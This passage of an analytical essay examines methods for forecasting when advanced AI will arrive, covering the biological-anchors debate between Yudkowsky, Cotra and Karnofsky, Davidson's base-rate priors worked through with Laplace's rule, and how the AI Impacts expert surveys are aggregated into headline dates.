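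The reply also proposed a test of Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and that computers were just too slow to run them. It called the claim false. On Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could apply all 1,000 visual operations to a million-pixel picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and he had already used several times that much computer time. A newer model would need about nine hours. If anyone had known how to write a program that could see, they could have left it running overnight and shown the result.

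This is a good objection to the claim that only speed was missing, but a weaker one to the claim that speed governs progress, because 44 hours is the time it takes to run one finished program once. Someone who needed a thousand trials to find the right program would wait five years on the PDP-10, and less than three minutes on a computer a million times as fast. Moravec made a similar point when he wrote that more power would let researchers compare rival schemes by experiment. In the 1998 paper he generalized this, claiming that AI tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware.

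Most of this is an argument for knowing the capacity of computers. A researcher who waits two days for each result can tell that the computer is too slow without counting any neurons. Moravec needed the brain estimate to get from "too slow" to "a million times too slow", and from there to a date. That step also depends on the premise that programmers will need roughly as many operations as the brain does.

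### A later defence of hardware

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about AI forecasting, defended the emphasis on hardware in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* in 2021. The computing available to AI had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few. Shulman concluded that a forecast should include computing, labour and time, but give computing the most attention.

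Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, objected that a constant amount of labour can still produce steadily better algorithms. Slow growth in the number of researchers therefore doesn't show that their ideas matter less.

The discussion included evidence from chess. Modern software could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the computing that the winning program, Fritz, used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a thousandfold, which makes hardware look much more important than software. But software also looks indispensable, because programs from 1995 could not play at the level of 2015 on any realistic amount of computing.

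Mark Xu suggested that the two results may be reconciled if each algorithm makes good use of extra computing only up to some limit, and new algorithms help in large part by raising that limit. If so, a forecaster who knows only the hardware trend can't tell how long extra computing will keep improving performance.

### Three quantities, two of them unknown

Yudkowsky starts from a similar point in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He says the date of AGI depends on three things: how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first, but nobody knows how to plot knowledge or how the requirement falls as knowledge grows. He thinks Moravec's brain estimate describes the computing needed to run the design that evolution produced, which is none of the three.

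He illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, it wouldn't give a date, because nobody knows what the minimum is today. The joke is a good argument that a growth rate alone isn't enough for a forecast, but the rate is still useful, since anyone who later learned the minimum would need it to work out a date.

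Yudkowsky's main argument against the brain number is an analogy with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People see that this comparison is silly because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. Yudkowsky expects brains and AGIs to use computation just as differently, and he thinks comparing them in FLOP/s seems reasonable only because people know so little about either.

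Training neural networks with more computing has usually made them more capable, whereas giving a program more electricity never has, so computing is a sensible quantity to track. But this evidence comes from experiments on machines and doesn't show how much computing corresponds to a person.

A better defence of the brain number is that biology has influenced AI research. Researchers borrowed the idea of neural networks from the brain, and some of them study it for further ideas. The more closely they copy its design, the more reason there is to expect AI to need a similar amount of computation. But children don't learn by predicting trillions of words of text, so the copying has been loose at best, and an estimate based on it should have a wide margin of error.

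Yudkowsky has a fictional Moravec argue that evolution designs blindly, so engineers with as much computing as a brain should be able to match it with only modest overhead. Yudkowsky replies that, by the same reasoning, supercomputers of 1988 should have matched the vision and agility of spiders. The test is fair and counts heavily against the idea that having the computing to run a brain is enough to match one. The missing software could still arrive later, so the example doesn't show that the amount of computing is irrelevant.

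### What better methods could save

Yudkowsky was confident that a mind as capable as a human one could be built with fewer operations per second than the brain uses. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything the brain does quickly takes only about 100 successive steps. A chip can do around a billion successive steps a second. A fast sequential processor can simulate a thousand slow parallel ones, but the reverse isn't always true, because some steps have to wait for the results of others.

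He also pointed out that the brain uses about half a million times the minimum energy that physics requires for its computation. This is weaker evidence, because a brain can waste energy without wasting operations.

Both points concern what is possible for someone who knows exactly what to do. Yudkowsky imagines a textbook from the future that explains how to build an AI on a home computer from 1995. If such a textbook is possible, an AI could need less computing capacity than the brain has. But people may not discover the textbook's contents soon, so even a correct argument about efficiency doesn't establish when advanced AI will arrive.

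Cotra had assumed a steady rate of algorithmic progress, which Yudkowsky thought could not describe how AI had developed. He took this assumption to imply that 2006 methods could have produced a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times the computing of AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 program. But in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers. The team that won a Netflix film-recommendation contest in 2007 averaged 107 separate models, because nobody had a standard way to get better results by training one much larger model.

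Cotra replied in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that she defined the requirement differently. She imagined giving a large team of good researchers an enormous budget in a given year, and two to five years to finish the task. The requirement is the amount of computing they would buy under their best plan. The team could invent new methods along the way, so it wouldn't be limited to the techniques of its starting year. She thought such a team could have matched AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more computing, but was unsure how much more.

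This answers the charge that the requirement has no clear meaning. But the requirement can't be measured directly, because nobody can give a team from 2006 a quadrillion dollars and see what happens. Cotra's figures therefore depend on a judgement about what researchers would invent.

### Dating an invention, and a concession

Yudkowsky's most general argument is that people can sometimes foresee that a technology will come, but hardly ever when. Some people predicted aircraft and nuclear weapons long in advance, while others thought each was 50 years off when it was two years away. On this view, even if the biology were better, a precise estimate of the brain's capacity would mostly give false confidence.

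The examples are good evidence that experts can miss something imminent. They are weaker evidence about how often dated forecasts succeed, because nobody in the dialogue counts the successes. They also concern the year of an invention, but a probability spread over decades can be useful without naming the right year.

The fictional representative of Open Philanthropy in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* then points out an apparent inconsistency in Yudkowsky's position. If people will reliably find methods that need less computation, Cotra's date is at least a rough upper limit, so it is informative. If the unknown methods could equally well need more computation, Yudkowsky has no grounds for saying that the date is too late. Yudkowsky concedes that the objection has some merit. He replies that the biological estimate, taken on its own terms, provides very little information about when AGI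 will arrive, and that, separately, his own view of AI led him to think Cotra's dates were too late. He wouldn't name a median year, but admitted that his behaviour implied one well before 2050.

The two opinions are consistent, but the one about lateness needs separate evidence. The main evidence in the dialogue is that knowledge accumulates, which indicates the direction of change but not its speed. For readers who insisted on using biology, Yudkowsky suggested a scale that runs from the computing used by all of evolution, which he put at around 10⁴³ operations, down to the computing used by one brain. As people learn more about building minds, the computing required should move down the scale. The training methods of 2020 had already lowered it by about ten orders of magnitude. He presented this as a slightly better version of a mistake, but it does use brain numbers to infer which way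 an estimate is likely to be wrong.

He also rejected the idea that uncertainty should push a forecaster towards later dates. A distribution with a median 50,000 years away is very uncertain in the sense that it is extremely spread out. But it gives roughly a 99% chance that AGI will not arrive in the next thousand years, which is a bold claim. Distrusting an early forecast is therefore not enough reason to adopt a later one, such as 2050.

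### Limits in place of a date

Karnofsky (2021), in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, said that most of the criticism addressed a claim the report did not make. Cotra was estimating when developers could afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, not predicting that they would do so. If a cheaper method turned up first, AI would arrive sooner, so the date is a soft upper limit.

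Cotra, however, treated her median as a rough central estimate and not purely as a limit, because she thought the model's probabilities were too high for dates around 2025 and too low for dates around 2075. She attributed these errors to the model leaving out both missing data and other routes to AI. She acknowledged that she was weighing many considerations in her head. That is reasonable, but it makes the median hard to check, because no calculation shows how much the adjustments cancel out.

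In his essay on Cold Takes, his blog, Karnofsky gave his own probabilities for transformative AI, along with the range of opinions he could sympathise with:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he found understandable |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10–50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33–90% |

These figures are based only partly on the brain. Cotra's numbers imply that by 2060 developers could afford to train models ten times the size of a brain on very demanding tasks, and they would have had 40 years to solve other problems. Karnofsky would be mildly surprised if they had not succeeded by then. He normally equates mild surprise with a probability of 60–65%, but here he lowered it to 50% because he thought such a dramatic claim carried a burden of proof, and neuroscience doesn't determine the size of that reduction.

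The upper limit also depends on the compute-heavy method working. Karnofsky thought a design not too far from GPT-3's would probably work, given enough computing and decades of further invention. Yudkowsky suspected that larger versions of GPT-3 would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. If he had been right, developers could have had all the computing Cotra specified and still failed, so the date would not have been an upper limit. Developers could test his suspicion by building larger models, but not from the brain or hardware numbers. Later models went far beyond GPT-4, though developers also changed how they trained and ran them.

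Yudkowsky had also noted that Cotra's median was 30 years away, which fits Platt's law, an old joke that forecasters always put AI 30 years away. He suspected that the adjustable inputs had produced a comfortable answer. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts don't follow the law very closely. His own median was 40 years away, and he knew people who had read the same report and chosen 15 years or less. The report therefore doesn't force everyone to one date, but this range of answers also shows how little it constrains their forecasts.

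Karnofsky didn't mind the comparison with Moravec either. He argued that if transformative AI arrives around 2060, a forecast made in 1988 of 2010 to 2020 was impressively close for such a distant and unfamiliar technology, and that it would look better still if AI came between 2025 and 2040. People disagree about whether Moravec made that forecast. Even if he did, being fairly close doesn't show that his brain estimate helped. Someone who knew nothing about the retina could have guessed "30 years" in 1988, and the resulting date of 2018 would have been about as close.

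Karnofsky's more modest claim is easier to accept. He valued the report mainly as a reason for people to stop assuming that AI was far off and could safely be ignored. He did not think it gave people who already expected AI soon, for unrelated reasons, an argument to change their minds. The usefulness of the numbers therefore depends on what the reader already expects.

### Fermi estimates and averaged anchors

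Alexander's 2026 review of Bio Anchors reopened the argument, this time over whether careful guesses can make up for missing knowledge. A critic of Bio Anchors compared Cotra's method to a Fermi estimate, in which someone breaks an unknown quantity into several simpler ones, guesses each and multiplies them. This often works surprisingly well. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two (0.3 orders of magnitude) in random directions, the typical combined error is √5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.67 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 4.7. If all five errors went the same way, the combined error would be a factor of 32.

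The critic tried the method on the number of car dealerships in the United States. The guesses were 300 million people who each buy a car every five years, two hours of a salesperson's time per sale, and ten salespeople per dealership who each work 2,000 hours a year:

(300 million ÷ 5) × 2 ÷ (10 × 2,000) = 6,000 dealerships.

The true figure was about 60,000. A sale probably takes longer than two hours, a typical dealership has fewer than ten salespeople, and they don't spend all their time with customers. Each of these mistakes made the answer too low, so they did not cancel. But everyone knows what a salesperson is, and better information about the inputs would correct the estimate. Changing the guesses to five hours per sale and four salespeople per dealership gives 37,500.

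The critic objected that some of the inputs to Bio Anchors could have errors too large to cancel out. If developers never repeat any part of evolution, the amount of computing that evolution did is the wrong quantity to use, and it could throw the estimate off by any amount. If an input is wrong by a factor of a million, the answer will be wrong by a factor of about a million, even if the smaller errors cancel.

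This objection applies most to the step from how much computing the brain does to how much a developer would need, because nobody has a tested account of how the two are related. Chip prices and training budgets have a clear meaning, and so does the question of how many FLOP/s would be enough to do what the brain does, even though the answers differ enormously.

Cotra tried to allow for such problems by using a weighted mixture of several anchors. But a mixture helps only if at least one anchor is close to the truth and the weights are sensible.

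Alexander's point that the highest and lowest anchors cancel did not reassure the critic. The critic imagined an economist who forecasts growth of 2.5%, with a range that runs from total collapse after the return of Christ to a ten-million-percent boom after aliens share their technology. Even if the extremes balanced, a prime minister would wonder how the economist had arrived at 2.5%. The critic saw a similar warning in the evolution anchor, because nematode worms did most of the computing it counts.

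The comparison is an unfair criticism of the evolution anchor as an upper limit, because a limit can be far too high and still be valid, even if the worms contributed little to human intelligence. The comparison is a fairer criticism of the anchor's use in the mixture, where the anchor has a 10% weight as an estimate of what training might actually take. Even if that estimate is poor, it doesn't discredit Carlsmith's work on neurons, which relies on separate evidence.

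The more serious problem is an error that the anchors share. Suppose six estimates each have an independent error of about two orders of magnitude, and all share a further error of three orders because biology is a poor guide to machines. Averaging them on a logarithmic scale would reduce the independent error to about 0.8 orders but leave the shared error at three, so the typical total error would fall only from 3.6 orders to 3.1. Adding more biological anchors would hardly help, but an estimate based on the performance of AI systems might, because it need not have the same error.

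A forecaster in this position can also decline to publish a single number. Another participant in the 2026 discussion once had to estimate the market for carbon-fibre car parts ten years ahead, and found that reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart. The resulting report explained why no single figure would be useful, and set out the possible paths and how to respond to each. Brain estimates can be useful in a forecast of that kind, which can give different dates for different estimates. Yudkowsky went further in 2021, advising people without special knowledge to adopt a general policy that would work with two years' warning or less.

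## Forecasts from base rates alone

A forecaster who doubts that the brain helps predict when advanced AI will arrive can ask how often comparable projects have succeeded. Davidson (2021) developed this approach for Open Philanthropy in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began at Dartmouth College. Once a year, this person learns how much effort went into AI research and whether anyone has built AGI, which Davidson defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what probability this person should give in 2021 to AGI being built by the end of 2036.

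Davidson's central estimate was about 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. The simplest version of his method, which uses no figure for brains or computers, gives about 4%.

### Laplace's rule

The method starts from a puzzle by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If all you know is that the sun has risen on each of N days, how confident should you be that it will rise tomorrow? Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising each day, and that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any observations. The probability that it rises tomorrow is then (N + 1) ÷ (N + 2).

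For AI, each year of research is a trial, and by the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures. The chance of another failure in 2021 is 65/66, and the chance of 16 more in a row is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 80%,

which leaves 20% for AGI by 2036.

Applied in 1956, the same rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, although ambitious projects rarely succeed that fast. Because the rule starts out so optimistic, its forecast is still too optimistic after 64 years without success. It also depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the chance of success within the first ten years rises to 99%.

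### A lower starting chance

Davidson kept the trials but set the chance of success on the first one at 1/N, with N much larger than Laplace's value of 2. In the simplest case, the forecaster's uncertainty about the true yearly chance, *p*, follows a curve proportional to (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻², which favours small values. By Bayes' theorem, each failure multiplies the curve by 1 − *p*, which has the same effect as raising N by one. So after *n* failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1 ÷ (N + *n*).

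The chance that the next year fails is (N + *n* − 1) ÷ (N + *n*), the chance that the one after it also fails is (N + *n*) ÷ (N + *n* + 1), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. The chance of at least one success in the next *m* years is

1 − (N + *n* − 1) ÷ (N + *n* + *m* − 1).

With Davidson's central value of N = 300, 64 failures and 16 years to go, this is 1 − 363/379, or 4.2%.

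A first-year chance of 1/300 means that AGI had an even chance of arriving by about 2255, 299 years after the 1956 starting point. So 64 years of failure is unsurprising, and it lowers the yearly chance only to 1/364. Davidson concluded that these failures are a poor reason to think AGI very unlikely soon. Someone who uses this method and gets a 1% chance of AGI by 2036 must have expected from the start that AGI would take many centuries. The failures matter more to optimists, because with a 1956 start the chance of AGI by 2036 cannot exceed 20%, however high the first-year chance.

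The formula also determines how fast the forecaster learns from failure. It treats the starting belief as equivalent to having seen one success in N trials. If the belief is instead equivalent to half a success in N/2 trials, each failure has twice the weight and the 4.2% estimate falls to 3.6%. Davidson found both versions reasonable.

### Choosing comparable projects

The result depends most on N, which Davidson chose by comparing AGI with four classes of events. The last column shows the formula's result for each class.

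| Comparison | First-year chance | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a scientific field is trying to build: lower bound | 1/3,000 | 0.5% |
| The same: conservative estimate | 1/300 | 4.2% |
| The same: optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 12% |
| Transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 8.9% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 7.7% |
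| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 6.4% |

Davidson considered the ambitious technologies the most relevant class. He listed 11 examples, which took a median of 75 years. Taken at face value, that median gives N = 76 and a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. But the list contains only successes, and AGI may be harder than most of them, so he used 1/300 as a conservative estimate. This correction, which more than halves the forecast, is a judgement because he had no matching list of failures.

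The conjectures have the best data, but Davidson considered them the least relevant. He called all the arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. His preferred range for the first-year chance, 1/1,000 to 1/100, gives a forecast of 1.5% to 9%.

### When to start counting

The field's founding in 1956 is the obvious place to start, but there are others. Philosophers began trying to represent rational thought with symbols around 1650, and people have arguably tried to automate their work since the first societies. This is how the starting date changes the chance of AGI by 2036:

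| First-trial chance | 2000 | 1956 | 1650 | 5000 BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% | 0.23% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.20% |

In the last column, a year in the Bronze Age counts as a full attempt at AGI, which is absurd. Davidson tried weighting earlier years by population, economic growth or technological progress. With these weights, the seven millennia before 1956 count as 139 to 220 modern years, and the figure in the middle row rises from 0.22% to about 3%.

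Starting the count of trials in 2000 makes little difference unless the chance of success on the first trial is high. That start date also depends on estimates of brain and computer capacity, which a forecast from base rates alone is meant to avoid. Davidson chose 2000 because that was roughly when $1 billion could first buy 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's estimate for the brain.

### Counting researchers instead of years

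Changing the unit from years to months doesn't distort the forecast if the forecaster sets the starting chance by asking what is plausible over a longer period, such as a 25% chance in the first century. There are then more trials, but each has a smaller chance of success. Changing from years to a quantity other than time does affect the forecast.

Davidson's alternative was to count each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. He used percentages because nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the effort required. If each additional researcher-year had the same chance of success, exponential growth in the field would concentrate most of the probability in a period of about 20 years.

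He estimated that AI research was growing by about 11% a year, judging by the number of published papers, against 4.3% for American research as a whole. A year of AI research therefore contains about 2.5 times as many 1% increases as a year in a typical field. The 64 past years count as about 159 trials and the next 16 as about 40, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is

40 ÷ (300 + 159 + 40 − 1) ≈ 8%.

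This is nearly double the first result, and it still requires no knowledge of brains or chips.

Counting the people who ask when AGI will arrive can give a much earlier date. A comment on *Report on semi informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post that introduced Davidson's work, argues that if their number grows exponentially until AGI arrives, the median person asks one doubling before the end. If the number doubled every seven years, someone asking in 2021 would expect AGI by about 2028. But someone using the same argument in 1990 would have expected it by 1997. The argument works only if the person asking is like a random draw from everyone who will ever ask, which nobody can check before AGI arrives.

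### Counting growth in compute

Davidson also treated each 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run as a trial. This requires a hardware forecast. He assumed that computing would become 100 times cheaper between 2020 and 2036, and that the cost of the most expensive training run would rise from about $4.6 million, for GPT-3, to either $100 million or $100 billion. Compute would then grow by 3.3 or 6.3 orders of magnitude.

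The forecast also requires a rough estimate of how much a given increase in compute is worth. One estimate compares compute with research effort, using the 44-fold gain from better algorithms that Hernandez and Brown measured. The others use the lifetime and evolution anchors from Cotra's draft.

| How the chance per trial is set | $100 million run | $100 billion run |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with research effort | 7% | 13% |
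| 50% chance by the compute of a human lifetime (10²⁴ FLOP) | 9% | 16% |
| 50% chance by the compute of evolution (10⁴¹ FLOP) | 13% | 22% |
| Even spread from 10²¹ to 10⁴¹ FLOP | 15% | 28% |

The evolution version assumes that AGI needs far more compute than the lifetime version does, but it gives a higher chance because it starts counting failures later. The lifetime version counts them from 1956 and implies that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2020, so its absence sharply lowers the chance of an early arrival. The evolution version starts at 10²¹ FLOP, about two weeks of a brain's computing, which developers had passed only recently.

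The even spread is the easiest to check. Davidson reserved 20% for requirements above 10⁴¹ FLOP, which leaves 4% for each of the 20 orders of magnitude below it. Developers had already covered about 2.7 of these without producing AGI, and ruling those out raises the probability for each remaining one to about 4.5%. The probability of AGI is therefore 15% over the next 3.3 orders of magnitude and 28% over the next 6.3.

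In this version, the estimate of the brain's capacity hardly affects the 15% figure. If the capacity were 10¹³ or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s instead of 10¹⁵, the lower end of the spread would move by two orders of magnitude, but the 15% would change by less than one percentage point. The assumed budget has a larger effect, nearly doubling the 15%.

Davidson's headline figure of 8% combines all of this. He began with weights of 30% each on counting years, researchers and compute, and 10% on AGI being impossible. He then lowered the weight of any version that had made AGI by 2020 look likely. The same mixture gives 20% by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35%. The headline figure is therefore not purely a base rate, though counting researchers alone also happens to give 8%.

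### Objections and replies

AGI has no natural reference class. Davidson's reviewers suggested alternatives to the ones he used, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and teleportation, and the time it took to realise technologies such as flight after people first conceived of them. He agreed that the choice is subjective but replied that several weak comparisons can together narrow the range. They do narrow it, but the highest probability of AGI by 2036 is still six times the lowest, even when each year counts as one trial.

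A comment on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated guide to the method, calls the prior useless because it has no clear-cut "first trial" to which anyone could give a sensible probability. The objection holds for the first year taken literally, but a starting chance of 1/300 is equivalent to a 25% chance of success within a century, which people can argue about sensibly.

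The formula also assumes that the chance of success is the same in every trial, but research builds on earlier results, and AGI was hardly possible in 1957. Davidson tried a model in which AGI requires several independent achievements. He kept the chance of success within the first century the same, so the model moves probability from the early years to later ones. With two required achievements the 4.2% rises to 5.4%, and with 100 it rises to 6.9%.

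The rise depends on not knowing how many achievements are still missing. Under Laplace's rule, one missing achievement has a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. If three independent ones are missing, the chance that all three arrive by then is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Someone who could count what current AI lacks would therefore learn much more than they could from the formula.

The method's most serious weakness is that it ignores what AI systems can do. Every year without AGI lowers the estimated yearly chance, whatever else happens. At the end of 2026, after 70 years without AGI, the calendar-year version gives a 10/379, or 2.6%, chance of AGI by 2036. The figure would be the same if AI had not improved at all since 2020.

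Davidson left this evidence out because he wanted to know what to believe before considering it, and he accepted that it could point either way. In 2021 he thought the gap between existing systems and AGI was a reason to think AGI less likely in the next few years. Assuming no AGI by 2025 cut his central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. He also wrote that the method isn't useful where people can measure progress towards a goal directly, as with the number of transistors on a chip, or where better information settles the matter, as when Apple has announced the release date of the next iPhone.

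### A starting point for other evidence

A base rate still affects the answer when the other evidence is good but not decisive. Suppose a forecaster judges the recent progress of AI to be ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Bayes' theorem then multiplies the odds by ten, which raises Davidson's central estimate from 8% to 47%, his low estimate from 1% to 9%, and his high estimate from 18% to 69%. Two people who agree about the new evidence could therefore still disagree about whether AGI is likely by 2036. If the evidence were a thousand times as likely, all three estimates would rise above 90%, and the choice of reference class would hardly matter.

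This roughly quantifies the burden of proof that led Karnofsky to lower his own probability. It also weakens the case for dismissing a forecast of AGI within decades as too extraordinary to consider, because a few percent is an ordinary starting probability and moderately strong evidence can raise it a long way.

A forecaster who updates in this way must avoid counting the same evidence twice. Much of AI's recent progress came from larger training runs, and the compute version already raises the probability to account for those. Anyone who plans to add evidence about hardware or performance later can avoid double counting more easily by starting with the calendar-year version.

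## Asking experts for the date

A forecaster can also skip the calculation and ask people who work on AI when advanced AI will arrive. Their answers may draw on things that a base rate ignores, such as what current systems can do and which problems researchers have failed to solve for years. But respondents rarely have to explain how they chose a date, so it is hard to tell how much they relied on knowledge of brains and computers.

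### The survey of AI researchers

AI Impacts has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI since 2016. For the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals during the previous year. In the journal version of the paper, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues checked for bias in who took part and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is reassuring, but people with strong opinions about the date may still have been more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues also warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

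The survey has two questions about human-level performance: when machines will surpass people at every task (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI), and when they will do so in every occupation (full automation of labour). Both concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the one about full automation.

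Grace and colleagues also varied whether respondents answered in years or probabilities. They asked a randomly chosen half how many years it would be until the chance of HLMI reached 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years.

The two forms of the question give different results, which suggests that people don't have a settled forecast in mind. In the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulates, the median respondent given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance on HLMI arriving within 20 years. The median respondent given fixed years put only a 30% chance on it arriving within 20 years, and 50% within 40 years. People may be treating the years they are offered as a guide to what range of answers is sensible.

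The form of the question makes an even larger difference for full automation. The median answer was 70 years when experts were asked how long it would take for the chance to reach 50%, and 10% when they were asked for the chance within 50 years. Asking about fixed years also produced later dates in earlier rounds of the survey. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues give the two equal weight.

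### Turning three answers into one date

Each person supplies three points, and the analyst draws a curve through them. Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers that is often used for waiting times. When the survey fixed the probabilities and asked for years, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A gamma curve that reaches 50% at 20 years can reach 10% at about 5 years and 90% at about 53, so it fits these answers well.

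Other answers fit badly, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't pass through every possible set of three points. Adamczewski found that the fitting procedure tended to match two points and miss the third. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with more flexible curves that pass through all three points, but this hardly changed the combined result.

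The next step, combining the curves, matters much more. For each calendar year, Grace and colleagues take the mean of everyone's probability that HLMI has arrived by then, and the headline date is the year in which this mean reaches 50%. Averaging the years themselves doesn't work, because a few people give enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, although the median was 50.

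An alternative to the mean is the median probability for each year. Suppose five people put the chance of HLMI by 2060 at 2%, 5%, 10%, 90% and 95%. The mean is about 40% and the median is 10%. The two high answers raise the mean, but the median would still be 10% if both had been 11%. In the survey, the median is lower than the mean for early years and higher for late years, so it produces a narrower distribution.

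The arithmetic mean has a flaw too, because it barely changes when a small probability becomes much smaller. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the mean is 5.5%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the mean falls only to 5.05%, although that person now thinks the event ten times less likely. Taking the geometric mean of the odds would give 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. Adamczewski couldn't use that method on the survey, because many of the fitted curves come so close to 0 or 100% that a single one would force the combined answer to the same extreme.

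He preferred the median and also merged the questions about tasks and occupations into one estimate. The table compares his result with the earlier method. (His figure for the 50% date of full automation is 2110, six years earlier than the one Grace and colleagues published.)

| Event and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks (HLMI), mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
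| All occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The same survey can therefore support a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2110. Adamczewski found that the reports he looked at mentioned the HLMI date far more often than the full automation date, so the public has mostly heard 2047. He doesn't claim that 2073 is right. He has only moderate confidence that merging the two questions is an improvement, and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean.

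His firmest recommendation is to show how much the researchers disagree. The middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for arrival by 2048. Their answers for full automation by 2080 or 2100 cluster near zero and near certainty, so an average of around 50% would match almost nobody's answer. Yet when Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

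### How the dates have moved

The 352 respondents to the 2016 survey gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061. Six years later, 738 respondents gave almost the same date. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reported it as 2059, which Grace and colleagues later corrected to 2060. The wait had shortened by about as many years as had passed, as one would expect if nothing in that time had surprised the researchers much.

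In a single year, the experts' date for advanced AI moved from 2060 to 2047, and their date for full automation moved from 2164 to 2116. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its questions as nearly identical to those of the earlier rounds, so new wording can't explain the change. The survey had also expanded from two conferences to six venues, but this didn't appear to affect opinion notably.

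A fourth round followed in December 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarises the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", but not every milestone moved closer. In 2023, respondents expected AI to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2050. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that the median estimate in the 2024 survey was about 2054, but that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

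### What the answers rest on

The gap between HLMI and full automation is the best evidence that many respondents don't calculate their dates. An occupation is either a complicated task or a collection of tasks, so when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should already be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. But in all three surveys from 2016 to 2023, respondents put full automation more than 60 years after HLMI.

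Someone forecasting from hardware would find it difficult to justify a 69-year gap between automating every task and automating every occupation. If effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, it would increase by 38 orders of magnitude in that time. If it only doubled every 2.5 years, the rate at which Cotra expected the price of computing to halve, it would still increase about 200 million times. It is hard to see why automating every occupation should need that much more computing.

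There are more charitable explanations. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption, so some respondents may have allowed for wars or other disasters when answering the question about full automation. That question also follows several about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and thinking about real jobs may make people more cautious. Respondents may also have considered adoption despite the instructions, or assumed that occupations include physical work but tasks do not.

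The last of these explanations fits poorly with another result. Grace and colleagues asked people to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare came third, and management and the arts completed the top five. Some healthcare jobs require manual skill, but automating most of the occupations on this list doesn't seem to require robots.

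Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with only half as much of one of five inputs: researchers' effort, the fall in the cost of computing, work on training data, funding, or progress in algorithms. On average, respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researchers' effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it the least.

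So the researchers think hardware matters, but they rated all five inputs as important. The differences were small enough that Grace and colleagues take the answers as evidence against the view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress. Individual estimates varied widely. Many people answered that halving an input would have made no difference or would have wiped out all progress, which suggests that some misunderstood the question.

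Respondents can also rank hardware first without using a hardware figure in their forecasts. They can believe that chips matter without knowing how many FLOP/s a chip performs, how fast the price of computing is falling or what the published estimates of brain capacity are. No published study seems to have measured whether respondents know these figures. The organisers could ask each person to estimate brain capacity and hardware growth, then check whether people with higher estimates of brain capacity give later dates. They could also show the published figures to a random half of the respondents and compare the two halves' dates.

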